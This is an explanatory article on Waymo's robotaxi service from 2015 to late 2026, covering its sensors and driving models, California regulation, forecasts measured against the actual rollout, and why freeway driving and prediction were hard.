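# Waymo's robotaxi rollout since 2015: why it was slow and what it shows about AI reliability

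## What a robotaxi is and what Waymo runs today

A robotaxi is a taxi with no human driver. Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, runs a robotaxi service in American cities. A passenger orders a ride in a phone app, an empty car pulls up, and software does all the driving until the passenger gets out. Waymo grew out of a project that Google started in 2009, and by the autumn of 2026 its cars were giving more than half a million rides a week.

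In September 2026, Waymo reported that over 270 million driverless miles its cars had 82 percent fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had in the same cities, and 95 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse. But on November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred the cars from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety". The DMV did so because the cars kept driving into active construction zones, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026).

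A robotaxi may have few collisions and still misread a closed lane that a newly licensed teenager would recognize, so it is not obvious what "reliable" means for a machine that drives among people. The answer bears on why Waymo reached the public years later than its leaders had predicted.

### Levels, limits and the people in the background

Engineers grade driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5, and the middle levels differ mainly in who has to step in when something goes wrong. In a Level 2 car, the software steers and brakes, but the driver must always watch the road and respond if, for example, a mattress falls off the truck ahead. A Level 3 car does more on its own but still needs a human operator, according to a 2026 paper from the California State Assembly. Waymo's cars are Level 4. The passenger may be blind or asleep, so the software has to handle the mattress by itself. If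 it cannot go on, it must bring the car to what California's regulators call a "minimal risk condition", which usually means pulling over and stopping.

A Level 4 system drives only inside its operating domain, meaning the places, road types, speeds and weather in which regulators have approved it. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), a filing with California's taxi regulator, describes a domain that includes every type of road from freeways to driveways, every speed limit, all hours of the day, and all rain and fog. The domain excludes roads with widespread snow or ice, and everything outside a boundary on a map.

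Waymo can also choose to shrink the area, for an hour or for months, so the domain on paper is usually larger than the area where people can get a ride. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, found that the company's reporting area in California had more than tripled in one quarter, to 6,298 census tracts, and interpreted the increase as "a statement of intent" more than a measure of growth.

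Rider-only miles are miles driven with nobody at the wheel, including those with no rider, despite the name. A car that drops someone at an airport and drives eight miles back empty adds eight rider-only miles. By Hubbard's figures, Waymo's cars carried no passenger for 47.9 percent of the miles they drove in California in the third quarter of 2026. Crash rates per rider-only mile include empty miles in the denominator.

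During testing, an employee sits at the wheel as a safety driver, which Waymo calls an "autonomous specialist", and can take over. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the company has continued testing on freeways with specialists aboard since the November order. If one of those cars heads for a line of cones, the specialist can grab the wheel. Waymo tells regulators that its drivers may take over whenever they see fit and are more likely to do so in unusual traffic. That is sensible, but it means that supervised miles show less about how the software handles unusual traffic.

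A car in service has no such person, but remote assistance staff look at its camera feeds when it gets stuck. If a moving van blocks a narrow street, for example, the software sends a request, and an employee tells it that the van won't be leaving soon or suggests a way round. Waymo describes this help as "information and suggestions", and gives routing away from an obstruction and making a multi-point turn as examples. Separate teams talk to passengers, deal with the police after a collision, and drive out to retrieve a car that cannot move.

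### One decision, from the sensors to the brakes

Suppose a Waymo car is driving 25 miles an hour down a residential street lined with parked cars, and a woman steps out from between two of them.

Some of the work took place long before the woman left the curb. Ahead of a launch, people drive the routes by hand to record every street, as AI Magazine's *How Waymo's Technology Works* (2025) describes, and Waymo uses the recordings to build a map of lane markers, curbs, stop signs and crosswalks. Some shops have roller shutters and curb cuts that make them look like driveways, and the map records which ones a vehicle could actually pull out of (Waymo, 2020). On the road, the software matches the map against live sensor readings to fix the car's position, since a satellite signal can drop out. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls the map a "prior",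 a starting expectation to compare with what the sensors find. Because the curb and the parking lane are already on the map, the computer can use its processing power for what is new, in this case the woman.

Three kinds of sensor can detect her. Lidar fires laser pulses and times their return to measure shapes and distances in three dimensions, day or night. Cameras add the color and detail needed to read signs and traffic lights. Radar uses radio waves to measure distance and speed, and it keeps working in rain, fog and snow. The car also has microphones, which detect sirens but not pedestrians. While the parked cars still hide most of her body, the lidar might return only a few points from her head and shoulders, and the cameras might capture only a small patch of hair and coat.

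A neural network, a program that learned its task from examples, then merges these readings. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) calls this network the sensor fusion encoder. It pairs lidar distances with the matching camera pixels and outputs a set of objects with positions, such as two parked cars and a person. In Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, gave a similar example, an object appearing from behind a parked car, to explain why the encoder has to be fast. "Milliseconds really matter," he said. At 25 miles an hour, a car covers about 1.1 meters in a tenth of a second.

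A slower model, which Waymo trained with the help of Google's Gemini, runs alongside it and interprets the scene as a whole. It is mainly useful in unusual situations. Waymo gives the example of a vehicle on fire ahead, where the lanes may be clear but the robotaxi should still turn around. Waymo acknowledges that models of this type are too slow for real-time control and weak at judging space, so it does not rely on them alone.

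Both networks send their output to a third, the world decoder, which predicts what everyone nearby may do and proposes paths for the car. The woman might keep walking, freeze, or jump back, and a cyclist behind the car might swing out to pass. Which paths are better depends on the combination of these movements, and the choice might be between braking hard in the lane and braking while edging left, if the left is empty.

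A separate validation layer then checks the proposed path against physical limits and traffic law, and blocks it if it risks a collision. The car brakes only after this check. The cycle then repeats immediately with new readings, because the woman may have changed her mind. Waymo says that if the main system fails to respond, an independent collision-avoidance system can slow or stop the car, and a second computer can bring it to a safe halt.

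Whether the car stops in time depends largely on how fast it was going before she appeared. With hard braking on a dry road, a car needs roughly nine meters to stop from 25 miles an hour and under six from 20, not counting the distance it covers while reacting. Software that slows from 25 to 20 because parked cars block its view therefore shortens the stop by about three meters, even if it detects her no sooner.

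Most of what outsiders know about this design comes from Waymo. The writer at Understanding AI interviewed Dolgov but still had to guess from an older research paper how the system represents each object. The broad outline is probably right, since it agrees with Waymo's published research, but a diagram doesn't show how well each part works.

### The service in late 2026

Even the number of cities is uncertain. In November 2026 Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, gave 13 operating areas, citing the company. Holt (2026), in *Waymo robotaxi rides are now open to the public*, had already counted 14 in September, and both Paoletto and Potter give 15. Herger (2026), in *4 Million Trips Per Month?*, reproduces a list of 14 areas and notes that the total is 15 if San José is counted separately from San Francisco. Herger also uses the figure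 of 13 in the same article, but nobody explains it. It may merge two neighboring areas or be out of date.

The list is more useful for showing where the cars are. San Francisco has more than 1,200, Los Angeles more than 900 and Phoenix more than 500. Together these three cities have about two thirds of a fleet of at least 3,800. San Antonio, Denver, San Diego and Tampa have a few dozen each, so the number of cities somewhat overstates how widely the service is spread. By October the fleet had reached 4,000 to 4,500 cars, according to *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (Herger, 2026). *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) cites people familiar with the company's plans who say it wants 8,000 cars by the end of 2026 and 20,000 a year later.

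The most reliable ride figures come from California, where operators must report them. Hubbard puts the state's total at about 357,000 a week in September 2026. In January, Waymo reported more than 450,000 a week nationally. California has a little over half the fleet, and each car there gives around 170 rides a week. The national total would be about 500,000 a week if cars elsewhere gave half as many rides each, and near 650,000 if they gave the same number. Herger's estimate of four million a month, or more than 900,000 a week, looks too high. It includes 1.4 million monthly rides in the San Francisco area alone, but the whole state, including Los Angeles, recorded 1.53 million in its best month.

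Waymo uses two generations of hardware. The fifth is on Jaguar I-PACE electric cars, with 29 cameras each. The sixth has 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars by AI Magazine's count, and Waymo (2026) says that it costs less and handles winter weather better. It is installed on the Ojai, an electric van from the Chinese maker Zeekr, which opened to all riders in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles in August 2026 (Washenko, 2026). The next vehicle to use it is the Hyundai IONIQ 5, which still had a specialist at the wheel in July.

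News reports often use "launched" without distinguishing between the stages of Waymo's rollout in a city. Waymo first runs driverless cars for its own employees, sometimes with their guests. Then it invites people from an interest list, and finally it lets anyone with the app order a ride. In Houston, Waymo opened the service to invited riders in February 2026, carried more than 100,000 of them, and dropped the list only on August 20. In Denver, San Diego and Tampa, it was carrying employees in July. Headlines described a public opening in those cities on September 1, but *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reports that Waymo was admitting users gradually, after tens of thousands had signed up.

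### Who regulates it

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, does not license robotaxi services before they open. Its Standing General Order requires operators to report crashes of automated cars. NHTSA also oversees recalls, in which a company formally declares a safety defect and its remedy, which for a robotaxi is often a software update. One such recall in 2026 covered nearly all of Waymo's fleet (eWeek, *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*).

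States grant permission to drive, and California splits the job between agencies. The DMV decides whether the cars may use public roads, and must be satisfied that they pose no unreasonable risk. It issues separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one, and deployment. By the California State Assembly's count, 36 companies hold permits to test with a driver and six have received permits to test without one. New DMV rules in 2026 allow driverless cars to be cited for traffic violations and let emergency officials order a fleet to leave or avoid an area within two minutes, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*.

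The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) regulates the taxi side of the service: fares, insurance, and a plan for keeping passengers safe. A company needs approval from both the DMV and the CPUC, and the second can come months after the first. The DMV cleared Waymo for San Diego and Sacramento in November 2025, and the CPUC did so in August 2026. Between the two approvals, San Diego's transit agency filed a protest. It argued that cities should have a say and that stalled cars could block its trolleys, citing a San Francisco power outage in December 2025. The CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) rejected the protest without ruling on whether the safety concern was valid, on the grounds that road safety was the DMV's responsibility and local control was a question for a separate rulemaking.

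## What was forecast for Waymo and when each step arrived

Between 2015 and 2026, Waymo's leaders made several public predictions about when driverless cars would arrive and how many there would be. These predictions were nearly always too optimistic. How far off they were depends on what counts as arriving, so the timeline shows who could ride at each step.

| Date | Step | Who could ride |
|---|---|---|
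| October 2015 | Google's prototype drives through Austin with no one at the wheel | Steve Mahan, a blind man, alone in the car |
| November 2017 | Driverless testing near Phoenix | Employees |
| December 2018 | Waymo One, a paid service near Phoenix, with safety drivers | Invited riders |
| October 2020 | Driverless service near Phoenix | Anyone |
| June 2024 | San Francisco, after a period with a waiting list | Anyone |
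| November 2024 | Los Angeles, after a period with a waiting list | Anyone |
| March 2025 | Austin | Uber customers |
| June 2025 | Atlanta | Uber customers |
| November 2025 | Freeway rides around San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix | Customers who had opted in to new features |
| January to March 2026 | Miami, Dallas, Houston, San Antonio, Orlando | Invited riders at first |
| By September 2026 | Nashville | The public |
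| September 2026 | Denver, San Diego, Tampa | People who had signed up, gradually |
| By November 2026 | Las Vegas | The public |

The first service that anyone could use opened five years after Mahan's ride. Waymo took almost three years to go from driverless tests in Arizona to a driverless public service there.

The same stretch now takes weeks in some cities. Waymo announced on July 8, 2026 that driverless cars would soon start in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, and all three cities had public riders by the start of September. The wait is longer elsewhere, especially in cities or states without robotaxi rules, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Co-CEO Outlines Path to 1 Million Weekly Trips in 2026* (2026).

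### The son who would not need a license

In March 2015 Chris Urmson, the head of Google's self-driving project, ended his conference talk *How a driverless car sees the road* with a picture of two boys. He said that the older was 11 and would be old enough for a driver's license in four and a half years, and added, "My team and I are committed to making sure that doesn't happen."

That puts the deadline at about September 2019. Seconds earlier, Urmson had said of the release date that "it's hard to say because it's a really complicated problem", but others repeated the aim without the caution. The BBC's *TED 2015* (2015) described a much bigger aim, to make the technology "standard on roads within five years". In July, Google's *Q&A with Chris Urmson, Head of the Self-Driving Car Project* (2015) introduced Urmson as a father working to keep an 11-year-old from getting a license.

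Urmson's forecast missed by about one year, nearly five or more than seven, depending on what a robotaxi must do to replace a driver's license. Phoenix had a driverless taxi service 13 months after his deadline. San Francisco teenagers had to wait until June 2024, and even then they were too young to ride alone. Waymo only later introduced accounts for teenagers, first in Phoenix and then, in September 2026, in Nashville. Urmson's son is now about 23, and no robotaxi yet matches a license, which lets its owner drive to any town in the country, in snow or on a freeway.

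In the same talk, Urmson used numbers to show how hard the problem was. Human drivers make a mistake that leads to a crash about once in 100,000 miles. The software makes about ten decisions a second, or roughly 1,000 a mile, so to match a human it can make only one crash-causing decision in about 100 million. By then Google's test cars had driven more than 700,000 miles on roads, according to the BBC. An average human would make about seven such mistakes over that distance, so even a record with no such mistakes would have been weak evidence that the cars were much better than people.

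Urmson also showed the software dealing with traffic cones, a police car's flashing lights and a school bus. In 2026, California's freeway ban followed one incident in a construction zone and another with highway patrol cars, according to *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026), and federal investigators were looking into how Waymo's cars had behaved around stopped school buses in Austin. A clip can show that software is able to do something, but not how often it fails.

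Even the order of the steps was hard to foresee. Google started with highway driving in 2009, and Urmson called city streets "a whole new level of difficulty", but the public got rides on city streets first. Freeway rides came five years later, on November 12, 2025, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Launches Driverless Robotaxis on California, Arizona Freeways in First for US* (2025). By November 2026 Waymo offered them in five metropolitan areas, but it suspended them everywhere on November 11 of that year.

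### The 82,000 cars of 2018

In March 2018, three years after Urmson's talk, Waymo promised to add "up to 20,000" electric Jaguars, which it described as "enough to drive about a million trips in a typical day" (Waymo, 2018).

Sources differed on the deadline. Waymo announced that the cars would arrive "in the next few years", while Jaguar Land Rover (2018) planned to build them in the first two years of production. Fortune (2018) reported that they would join the fleet from 2020 and reach 20,000 in two years, and Jalopnik's *Google's Waymo CEO* gave 2022 as the end date. So 2022 is a fair deadline for judging the plan.

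A million trips a day from 20,000 cars is 50 trips per car. Waymo's cars in California now give about 170 rides a week each, or 24 a day. At that rate, 20,000 Jaguars would have given slightly under half a million rides a day. Waymo overestimated both the trips per car and the number of cars. In November 2026 it had about 4,500 cars of all models. Its national total of between 500,000 and 650,000 rides a week comes to 70,000 to 93,000 a day, less than a tenth of the plan, four years after the deadline.

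In May 2018, Waymo ordered up to 62,000 Chrysler minivans. Chrysler's parent company had delivered 600 by then and was to begin the new deliveries late that year, but Waymo gave no details of the terms (Fortune, 2018). Waymo retired its Chryslers in 2023. The two orders totaled up to 82,000 cars, and Waymo's fleet today is about 5 percent of that.

Fox News (2018) reported that Waymo's Arizona service "will include up to 62,000" minivans. "Up to" allowed any smaller number, and Waymo did not break any contract that outsiders could read, but few readers would have guessed that the real number would be in the hundreds.

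The same report contained a more testable forecast, that Waymo would be picking up passengers around Phoenix in cars with nobody in the driver's seat before the end of 2018. Waymo did open a service that December, but with safety drivers. The service without them arrived in October 2020, 22 months late. Waymo had forecast a wait of seven months and took 28, even though it had already been testing cars without drivers in the area for months. Urmson's much longer-range forecast was off by less in proportion, if Phoenix counts as fulfilling it.

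### Krafcik's limits

In March 2018 John Krafcik, Waymo's chief executive, explained how 20,000 Jaguars could theoretically provide a million trips a day. But on November 13, at a Wall Street Journal conference, he said that self-driving cars would not be everywhere for decades and would always have constraints, according to Bloomberg News' *Self-driving cars won't be the norm for decades* (2018). He could not foresee a day when the technology would work in all weather without some "user interaction". Waymo then had about 100 cars running in fully autonomous mode, six months after the order for 62,000.

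Krafcik has been right about weather so far. Widespread snow and ice are still outside Waymo's operating domain, and in late November 2026 the company paused service in the San Francisco Bay Area for about two days because of storms. It is too early to judge his forecast that ubiquity would take decades, although a few thousand cars in 15 cities are consistent with it.

Krafcik may have been too cautious on one point. Bloomberg News paraphrased him as saying that self-driving cars would need "driver assistance" for many years. If he meant a person at the wheel, he was wrong, because the public was riding without one in Phoenix 23 months later. If he meant any human help, the forecast still holds, because Waymo's remote staff answer queries from stuck cars every day. The paraphrase doesn't make clear which he meant.

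In the same talk, Krafcik said he intended Waymo to have a "material impact" on trucking and logistics within a couple of years, an optimistic forecast that has had less attention. Waymo put its trucking work on hold in 2023 to concentrate on taxis.

### One million rides a week

Waymo's most recent big target, a million rides a week by the end of 2026, is a seventh of its 2018 target. Co-chief executive Tekedra Mawakana gave this forecast in the second half of 2025, according to Technology Magazine's *Waymo Targets One Million Weekly Autonomous Trips by 2026*. In December, Waymo's *Delivering more for our riders in a year of incredible growth* (2025) described the company as on a path to that number. Mawakana repeated the target in February 2026, and the Miami Herald was still reporting it in May.

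Whether this was reasonable depends on how fast rides were growing. Periods are easy to compare by doubling time, which is the number of months that passed divided by the number of times the total doubled. Weekly rides rose from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, a 25-fold increase in 23 months. That is about 4.6 doublings, or one every five months.

| Month | Reported rides per week | Doubling time since the previous row |
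|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | 10,000 | |
| May 2024 | 50,000 | 5.2 months |
| April 2025 | 250,000 | 4.7 months |
| March 2026 | 500,000 | 11 months |
| November 2026 | "over half a million" | No new figure |

The May 2024 and March 2026 numbers are from *Waymo's now serving more than 500,000 paid robotaxi rides every week* (Oh). Waymo's figures are rounded and don't always agree. It reported more than 450,000 rides a week in January 2026 and more than 400,000 in February, so a difference of a few weeks or a few tens of thousands of rides means little.

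Still, the change of pace is far too large to be explained by rounding. If rides had kept doubling every five months after April 2025, Waymo would be giving about four million a week at the end of 2026. The company never forecast that. Its target of a million a week required two doublings in 20 months, half the earlier speed, so it had already allowed for a large slowdown. Growth then slowed by more than the target allowed. By February 2026, with about 400,000 rides a week and less than 11 months left, Waymo needed to double its rides every eight months to reach the target, and it had been taking longer than that.

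The national figure for weekly rides has hardly moved since March. FutureSearch, a forecasting service that uses AI, notes that Alphabet left the number out of its July and October earnings calls, and that a Waymo spokesperson still said "over half a million" on November 17. Ridership has probably kept growing, since weekly driverless miles rose by about half between the second quarter and late November, but miles are a poor guide to rides because so many are driven without passengers. Even if weekly rides had reached 650,000 by September, the doubling time since March would be about 16 months.

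FutureSearch's median forecast for the next official figure, expected in early 2027, is also 650,000, with a one in ten chance of 880,000 or more. Waymo will almost certainly fall short of one million, by between a third and a half.

### What slowed

California's monthly ride counts show the trend most clearly. By Hubbard's figures, rides in September 2026 were 50 percent above those of September 2025, a rate at which they double in about 20 months. Most of that growth came before the spring. Rides reached 330,400 a week in April, fell to about 315,000 in June and averaged about 288,000 in July and August, then jumped to 357,000 in September, 8 percent above April.

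The summer dip coincided with a pause in freeway rides from May to the end of July. Longer trips are less attractive without freeways, so some loss of riders would be expected, and the rebound came as access returned. But the pause cannot fully explain the dip, because growth in California was already slowing in the first quarter.

A shortage of cars does not fit the summer figures either. Waymo's cars in California drove 18 percent more miles in the third quarter than in the second but gave 3 percent fewer rides. Waymo had more driving capacity than it could fill, at least in the places where it was allowed to work. The California Public Utilities Commission did not let it carry passengers across a much larger part of the state until mid-August. While it waited, Waymo was probably getting closer to meeting all the demand in its existing areas, though Hubbard cites an analysis by Matthew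 Raifman that weaker demand was not the only cause. The ride counts alone are not enough to separate the effect of demand from that of limited coverage.

Outside California, Waymo has been adding cities much faster than rides. It began 2026 with five cities and had 15 by the end of October, according to *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026).

Waymo also forecast how many cities it would add, and the wording changed. In December 2025 it was "laying the early groundwork" for service in more than 20 additional cities in 2026. In February, when it raised $16 billion, it said the money would help it expand into more than 20 additional cities that year, including London and Tokyo. By the end of October it had started carrying passengers in ten additional cities, none of them abroad. If groundwork counts, Waymo has done what it said in December, since Hong lists another 15 American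 cities as "up next". Of the six cities Mawakana had named for 2026, Nashville, Las Vegas, San Diego and Denver have opened, but Washington and Detroit had not by the end of October.

### The skeptics

Skeptics' forecasts should be judged the same way, but many are hard to score because they gave no date. At a 2018 forum of the National Academies, the engineer Raj Rajkumar said that it would be "a while" before anyone could guarantee that a vehicle would be safe in all conditions. Eight years later nobody can, so Rajkumar was right, but his statement was vague enough to fit almost any outcome. In the BBC's report on Urmson's talk, Sven Beiker, who ran an automotive research center at Stanford, cautioned that driverless cars might still need human input in extreme circumstances. That has also held up, though the people who provide the input are in an office. Beiker also worried that people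 would forget how to drive, which matters less in a taxi because passengers never take the wheel.

An academic interviewed by Knowledge at Wharton made a forecast that was better because it could have failed. The academic expected autonomous vehicles to feel like part of our lives "at least partially, within the next five to 10 years". The interviewer mentions recent deaths in crashes involving self-driving cars, so the interview probably took place around 2018. The window would then run from about 2023 to 2028. The forecast has come true for people in San Francisco or Phoenix. The academic also expected the spread to be erratic, "moving fast at times, slowed up by unexpected constraints at other times", which describes the ride counts above fairly well.

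CarsGuide's *True autonomous cars will never work* is about Krafcik, and its claim concerns Level 5, a car that can drive anywhere in any conditions. Krafcik said, "Autonomy always will have some constraints". The headline could be read as a flat denial that driverless taxis would ever carry the public, but they were doing so by October 2020.

In May 2023, five years after the plan for a million trips a day, Waymo was giving 10,000 rides a week. Within three years it was giving 50 times as many. Doubters who had relied on the trend in 2023 to predict that the service would stay small would have been wrong, though their conclusion would have been reasonable at the time.

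### Date, scale and scope

Forecasts about Waymo have been wrong about date, scale or scope. A service can arrive as described but late, arrive much smaller than planned, or leave out some of the places and uses the forecaster had in mind.

| Forecast | Deadline | Outcome by early December 2026 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urmson, 2015: no license for an 11-year-old son | September 2019 | Phoenix opens 13 months late, San Francisco 57 months late, most of the country has no service | Date and scope |
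| Waymo, 2018: driverless taxis around Phoenix | End of 2018 | Opens October 2020, 22 months late | Date |
| Waymo, 2018: up to 20,000 Jaguars, a million trips a day | About 2022 | About 4,500 cars of all models, under 93,000 trips a day | Scale |
| Waymo, 2018: up to 62,000 Chryslers | None given | Waymo retired the model in 2023 | Scale |
| Krafcik, 2018: lasting limits, including weather | None | Snow and ice remain out of bounds | None so far |
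| Krafcik, 2018: an impact on trucking | About 2020 | Waymo put trucking on hold in 2023 | Scope |
| Mawakana, 2025: a million rides a week | End of 2026 | "Over half a million" in November | Scale |
| Waymo, 2026: more than 20 additional cities | End of 2026 | Ten added by the end of October | Scale |
| Academic at Knowledge at Wharton: part of our lives, at least partially | About 2023 to 2028 | True in some cities | None so far |

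Errors about dates are the easiest to forgive, because a city that gets its robotaxis two years late still gets them. These errors have also become smaller, if Denver and Tampa are a guide. Errors about scope are harder to foresee, because a forecaster may not notice that "no license" implies service in snow, on freeways and for 16-year-olds. A gap in scope can also reopen, as one did when Waymo withdrew its freeway rides. Krafcik's forecasts did best because he predicted limits on where the cars would work and left the dates vague.

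Waymo's planners have been wrong most consistently about scale, and a new forecast of scale is pending. *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) was the first to report the plan for 20,000 cars by the end of 2027. Waymo had once hoped to have that many Jaguars alone by 2022. Its recall filings covered 3,871 cars in June 2026 and 4,488 in November. At that rate the fleet would double in about two years, but reaching 20,000 on schedule would require doubling every six months. In early December, the first checkpoint, 8,000 cars by the end of 2026, was less than four weeks away.

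## The engineering problems behind each expansion

Waymo's expansions were hard for different reasons. On busy city streets, the software has to predict what other people will do. On freeways, it has to detect hazards much farther ahead, and in winter the car has less grip for braking. Roadworks make the stored map inaccurate, and a new city brings unfamiliar roads and driving habits. By late 2026, Waymo had solved some of these problems well enough to carry passengers every day, but others had forced it to withdraw from roads where it had already started service.

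### Guessing what other people will do

An unprotected left turn is a turn across oncoming traffic without a green arrow. Suppose a robotaxi is waiting to make one while a van approaches at 35 miles an hour. The lidar and radar can measure the van's distance and speed accurately, but they can't show whether its driver is about to slow down, turn right or speed up to beat the light. The turn takes perhaps five seconds, and in that time the van could cover almost 80 meters, so the software has to commit to the turn before the driver's intention is clear.

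The van's driver also reacts to the robotaxi, and may brake if it edges forward but will probably keep going if it hangs back. Similarly, a gap may open for a merging car only after it signals and starts to move over.

On a street full of double-parked vehicles, the software has to work out whether a stopped delivery van is waiting in traffic or parked. From behind, a van at a red light looks much like one whose driver is delivering a parcel, apart from clues such as hazard lights or an open rear door. The car should wait behind the first van but needs to go around the second. Software that always waits will rarely hit anything, but it will leave passengers stuck behind parked vans.

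Engineers first tried to divide such problems into pieces. Early systems had separate programs to detect pedestrians, track cars and notice when a light turned green. Waymo now calls this arrangement "modular spaghetti" that nobody can maintain at scale. A rule such as "turn if the nearest oncoming car is at least six seconds away" soon needs exceptions for cyclists, wet roads and drivers who wave the robotaxi through. Information also gets lost between the pieces. If the pedestrian program passes on only a position and a speed, the program that plans the route cannot take into account that the pedestrian is looking at a phone.

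Waymo's researchers found a better method by borrowing from language models. Their 2023 system MotionLM treats a road user's path as a sentence and each small movement as a word. After training on many recorded paths, it can continue a new one, much as a chatbot continues a text. Vanhoucke calls this "driving as a conversation" in the slides *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving*. The comparison is useful because the paths depend on each other. A model that forecasts the van and the robotaxi separately may predict that both will go first, while a joint forecast covers combinations, such as the van braking because the robotaxi has started its turn.

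Vanhoucke's slides also report that performance improves with model size, the amount of data, and the computing power available while the model runs. Engineers could therefore make progress by scaling up, without writing a rule for every kind of junction. The cars now make left turns and pass double-parked vans all day in San Francisco and Los Angeles. The software can still guess wrong, but this problem no longer keeps Waymo out of dense cities.

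### Training the driver

Waymo made the same change across the whole system, replacing many small programs with a few large networks. It now adapts one large model, the Waymo Foundation Model, to three jobs. One version drives, one simulates traffic, and one, called the Critic, looks for bad driving.

These full-size versions are too big for a car's computer, so Waymo trains smaller "student" models to reproduce their output, a technique known as distillation. The student that drives the car keeps much of the larger "teacher" model's ability and is fast enough to run on the road.

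Much of the early training data came from people driving by hand. Good drivers seldom get into trouble, so a model that learns to imitate them is trained on few examples of how to get out of it. If the model drifts slightly from the path a human would take, it may soon be in a situation its training never covered.

Simulation helps with this, but only if the simulated traffic reacts. If engineers replay a recorded drive and the new software brakes earlier than the original car did, the recorded car behind can't respond and drives straight through the robotaxi. In a closed-loop simulation, the car behind brakes or swerves. The software can then learn through reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with rewards for good outcomes and penalties for bad ones.

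Ordinary simulators still depend on what the fleet has recorded. The Waymo World Model, built on Google DeepMind's Genie 3, generates artificial camera and lidar data (Waymo, 2026). A Waymo spokeswoman told Transport Topics, a trade newspaper, that the model lets the company explore situations "never directly observed by our fleet". One demonstration starts from a real encounter with a vehicle going the wrong way and continues with generated images.

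The driving model also trains on real driving. The Critic flags poor driving on the road, and Waymo generates a better alternative for each case. The model trains on these alternatives, then returns to the simulator. By December 2025, the fleet had driven far more driverless miles than manually driven ones.

Waymo says the Critic is meant to keep the driving software from "grading its own homework", but the driver, simulator and Critic all come from the same underlying model. If that model has never learned that a particular arrangement of signs closes a road, the simulator may not generate that arrangement, and the Critic may not flag a car that drives past it. Waymo has other checks, including human experts and the separate layer in the car that checks each path, but outsiders cannot easily tell how well these make up for a gap that all three share. In *Navigating the Edge with the State-of-the-Art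 Insights into Corner Case Identification*, a review of 110 studies of rare driving cases, Shimanuki, Nascimento and colleagues (2025) noted that leading companies keep much of their method secret to protect their competitive advantage.

### Why freeways came after city streets

Freeways look like the easy case because they have no crosswalks or oncoming traffic. Lee (2025) notes in *Waymo is finally ready for freeway service* that Google's cars could already drive on freeways under supervision by 2013. Avoiding freeways also made riders' trips slower. In a 2023 race across Phoenix that Lee describes, a Tesla took the interstate and covered 21 miles in about 26 minutes, while a Waymo on surface streets needed nearly 55.

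Much of the difficulty comes from stopping distance. A car travels some way before its brakes engage and then some way while it slows:

distance = *v* × *t* + *v*² / (2 × *a*)

Here *v* is the speed, *t* the reaction time and *a* the braking rate. Because the speed is squared in the second term, going from 25 to 65 miles an hour, a factor of 2.6, multiplies the braking distance by almost 6.8.

| Case | Reaction time | Braking rate | Stop from 25 mph | Stop from 65 mph |
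|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious driver, the standard for road design | 2.5 s | 3.4 m/s² | 46 m | 196 m |
| Average driver | 1.1 s | 5.4 m/s² | 24 m | 110 m |
| Fast software, emergency braking, dry road | 0.5 s | 6.9 m/s² | 15 m | 76 m |
| Fast software, snow | 0.5 s | 2.2 m/s² | 35 m | 210 m |
| Fast software, ice | 0.5 s | 1.5 m/s² | 48 m | 302 m |

The design standard comes from the Texas Department of Transportation's *Stopping Sight Distance*. The average driver's figures and the braking rates for dry roads, snow and ice come from the Federal Highway Administration's guide *Engineering and Technical Concepts*. The half-second reaction time is an assumption, since Waymo's true figure would depend on how quickly the software recognizes the hazard.

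Even with quick software and hard braking, a car at 65 miles an hour needs about 76 meters to stop. Templeton, who writes about self-driving cars, says a typical older lidar could see well to about 70 meters, or 100 for large objects such as cars. A robotaxi relying on one could have stopped for a stalled truck but perhaps not for a ladder in the lane. Each extra half second the software took to decide whether to brake would also have added 15 meters to the stopping distance, compared with under six at 25 miles an hour.

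Range has since improved a great deal. Waymo (2024) says its sixth-generation sensors have a range of up to 500 meters, a distance a car covers in 17 seconds at 65 miles an hour. But detecting something at that distance is easier than recognizing it. A traffic cone 196 meters away looks about a quarter as tall and wide as one 46 meters away, and a lidar with evenly spaced beams would return about one eighteenth as many points from it.

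A robotaxi that can't determine how to proceed on a quiet street can stop and wait for remote assistance, but stopping in a freeway lane could get it hit from behind. Templeton is more optimistic because a freeway nearly always has a shoulder to pull onto. The shoulder helps only if the car can reach it, perhaps across two lanes and with a failing sensor.

Heavy trucks need even more room to stop. George (2024) reports in *Why Autonomous Trucks Are Harder Than Everyone Expected* that Chris Urmson, who left Google and co-founded the self-driving truck company Aurora, said a truck needs 150 to 200 meters to stop on a freeway. Urmson said companies moved into trucking because they thought freeways would be easier, and that "they were ill-informed".

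Much of the remaining work was on rare situations. In Axios' *Waymo to begin offering freeway rides in self-driving cars* (2025), Dmitri Dolgov called freeway driving "very easy to learn but very hard to master" without a human as backup. Waymo showed reporters its cars dealing with hydroplaning vehicles, flooding and animals on the road. *Self-Driving Cars on U.S. Freeways* reports that, to get enough practice, Waymo collected examples over millions of miles and then used simulation to vary details such as the weather or another driver's behavior.

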